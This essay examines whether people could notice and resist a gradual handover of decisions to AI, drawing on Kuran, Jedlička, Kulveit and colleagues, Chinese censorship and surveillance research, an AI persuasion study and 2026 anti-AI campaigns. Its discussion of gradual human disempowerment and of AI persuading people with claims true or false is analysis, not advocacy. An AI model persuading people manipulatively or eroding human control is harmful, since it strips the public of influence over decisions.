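*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses a similar model to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. They benefit from appearing loyal, but hiding what they think causes them psychological discomfort.

Suppose a Lowmark official gains 6 from appearing loyal and loses 4 from hiding her views, so she stays loyal. If the visible opposition grows until she gains only 3 from appearing loyal, she changes sides, which makes the opposition look larger to the next person. A minor event can therefore bring down a government that seemed secure.

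Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted victory, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the shah would survive.

If people in Lowmark were hiding their opposition, as many Iranians hid their hatred of the shah before the revolution, a lack of protest would be little evidence against eventual resistance. But they might sincerely like their cheap services and rising wages, and then there would be no hidden opposition for a small event to bring into the open.

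### A loss without a date

Gradual change also makes it hard to choose a moment to act. Suppose people in Lowmark hand over 1 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI every month. After five years they make only 55 per cent of the decisions they started with, yet no month was much worse than the one before. Someone who thinks things have gone too far has no particular reason to expect her neighbours to reach that conclusion at the same time.

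People may not experience the change as a loss. The New Republic quotes an experienced software engineer who described his job as "more like an AI manager now", because AI agents write and test the code he reviews. The essay's author thought the engineer seemed proud of it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what people are losing. Governments could track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are to understand. If Lowmark published these figures every year and the news covered them widely, they could become common knowledge and give people a date on which to react. But someone would have to decide how to count a decision that AI prepares and a minister signs, and ministers would have an interest in counting it as human.

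Disempowerment would not necessarily feel gradual to everyone. An insurance company might dismiss 5,000 people in one morning, or a faulty model might stop pension payments for a week. Such events could give people a reason to protest together even if the underlying trend were smooth.

### Does the thesis leave out conflict?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios are implausible because they treat people as onlookers. He criticises two similar accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse. In his view, people would also interpret what was happening to them, blame someone and organise, which could slow or reverse the process.

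Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, and he thinks this may make them better at organising than earlier generations. The New Republic's essay reaches the opposite conclusion because these professionals have no shared workplace and rarely think of themselves as labour. Neither offers much evidence about what displaced professionals do.

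Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI. Employees of AI companies and their suppliers would depend on the industry's growth and might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against those who had lost work or autonomy. In Lowmark, that bloc could include the electricians who wire data centres.

Jedlička's most original claim is that upheaval might come before the technology that people fear. A "technological singularity" is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI advances explosively. He defines a "social singularity" as the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of such AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If he is right, a widely believed forecast could be enough to make people act together before they notice that they have lost influence.

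The argument shows that resistance is possible, but not that it would come in time or succeed. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a social singularity is. He accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use.

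Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, so companies could use their profits from AI to turn both the law and public opinion against resistance, much as the tobacco industry did for decades.

In their view, even successful resistance can create a new weakness. If citizens ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains power over what they read. If they make the state more democratic instead, it becomes more exposed to whatever AI has persuaded voters to believe.

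However, the same connections could help people who resist. A strike that wins a law can change public opinion, which can win more laws. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually banned their advertising and indoor smoking. This suggests that societies can correct themselves even against a rich industry, but that the correction can take longer than most estimates of the automation gap. Workers might therefore persuade the public only after they had lost their leverage.

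### Censorship and surveillance

The best evidence on how governments prevent collective action comes from China. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study that tracked which of millions of posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services later disappeared. Censors left up much harsh criticism of officials and policies. They concentrated on removing posts about events that might bring people together offline, even when the posts supported the government.

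A government would do this if it worried more about common knowledge than about discontent. Officials can use separate complaints to find out where the problems are, but when people discuss a gathering, they learn that others might turn up. The posts date from 2011, and the government has since become less tolerant of criticism, so it may now distinguish less clearly between complaint and mobilisation. Most of the censors were also people, and AI could read far more messages at much lower cost.

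Xu Xu's 2021 study of Chinese counties found that as digital surveillance expanded, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep everyone reasonably content, and that surveillance lets them arrest those opponents and spend less on everyone else. This weakens the argument that Lowmark's rulers would look after drivers and electricians merely because a strike was possible.

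In Kuran's account, revolutions surprise governments because people hide what they think. Surveillance that detected private opposition early would also let a government deal with the people most likely to start a protest before anyone saw them protest.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. In places that had bought more, weather that would usually encourage protests led to less unrest. Facial recognition is cognitive automation, so the study supports the view that a government can weaken resistance without robots, though it still needs police.

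Food delivery riders in China do physical work but are managed by an app. One of them, Chen Guojiang in Beijing, ran chat groups with more than 14,000 members, gave other riders legal advice and publicised their complaints. Police detained him in February 2021 and held him for almost a year. Later in 2021, the authorities told delivery platforms to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. The government was evidently willing to improve riders' pay but not to let them form their own organisation.

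However, riders managed by app still protested. In a 2021 study, the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei found that couriers who worked directly through a platform were more likely to take collective action than those employed and supervised by local stations. When an app cuts everyone's rate at once, riders share a grievance, and they can discuss it in chat groups without a supervisor present. To avoid this, an employer could have AI set different terms for each rider, so that no two had quite the same complaint.

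All these studies concern an authoritarian state that controls the police and most of the media. Courts, independent unions and a free press would make the same methods harder to use in Lowmark, at least while people still ran those institutions and were willing to defend them.

### Persuasion by AI

A government or employer might not need to silence people if it could change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the main experiments, British participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

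AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

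In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared when people made a new decision after about 4.5 months. The participants were volunteers in paid studies who talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a political advertisement.

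Lowmark's employers would have less trouble getting attention, because their software talks to workers all day. A short-lived effect could also be enough if it lasted until a strike vote. But no one in these experiments was talking to an employer's AI about their own wages, and workers might trust it much less than they would trust a stranger with nothing at stake. The AI would also have to persuade them despite what they could see on their payslips.

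Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. If both sides had equally good systems, power might pass to the companies that supply them, which can decide what positions their AI will argue for. A union whose AI refused to write a strike leaflet would have to find another supplier or write the leaflet itself.

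Persuading people one at a time also doesn't create common knowledge. An AI could convince every driver in Lowmark that a strike was justified, and each might still believe she was the only one who thought so. So private conversations may work better for talking drivers out of a strike than for starting one, unless the AI also tells each driver how many others have agreed.

### Using software to organise

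Workers have already used fairly simple software to find out what they have in common. In 2020, people who delivered groceries for the American company Shipt suspected that a new algorithm had cut their pay, but none could tell a pay cut from a bad week. They sent screenshots of their payslips to an automated text service that a researcher had built, and the combined data showed that about 40 per cent of participants had lost pay. The workers now knew they shared a problem, but they didn't have enough leverage to fix it, and Shipt kept the new system.

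More capable AI could do much more of an organiser's work. It could translate meetings for a workforce that speaks ten languages, compare thousands of contracts, or explain labour law to someone who can't afford a lawyer. It could also collect pledges to strike and reveal them only once enough people had signed, so that nobody had to go first. With a pledge that took effect at ten signatures, each of the ten workers at the substation would know that the other nine were coming.

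Organisers would need a system that the employer couldn't read, and workers would need to believe that it couldn't. They would also need to know who their employer was, which is harder when, as on RentAHuman, the labels don't reliably show whether an employer is human. Software makes it easy to send messages and collect pledges, but workers would still need money for rent during a strike.

### Opposition to AI in 2026

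Many people already dislike AI. In an NBC News poll of registered American voters in March 2026, 46 per cent viewed it negatively and 26 per cent positively. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, though nearly all of that increase had happened by 2023. These polls don't show what people would give up to stop AI, and many of those who are worried about it use it themselves.

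Unions have changed some decisions. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract they won lets studios use AI but bars them from making writers use it and from treating its output as a writer's work when deciding credit. In New York, transport unions opposed a plan to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, and Governor Kathy Hochul dropped it in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature. But California's governor vetoed union-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy driverless lorries, and Hyundai's workers won information about robots but no veto. These cases suggest that unions can delay or shape automation where they are already strong.

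Local opposition to data centres has spread further, including among people with few ties to unions. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025, most of them delayed. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer then changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project outside the city.

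In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills. In April, Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which The New Republic describes as a freeze on construction until federal safeguards are in place. Sanders also proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, which would do more than a freeze to change who benefits from AI.

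These campaigns have changed where companies build and what they pay for, but have done little to change how much authority firms and governments give to AI. Many opponents care mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and a company can address all three without letting residents decide anything about the software.

A data centre is also unusually easy to organise against, because it needs a site and often a public hearing, where opponents can see how many of their neighbours have come. A bank that replaces its loan officers only has to sign a software contract. If a town refuses to have a data centre, the bank can still run the software hundreds of miles away.
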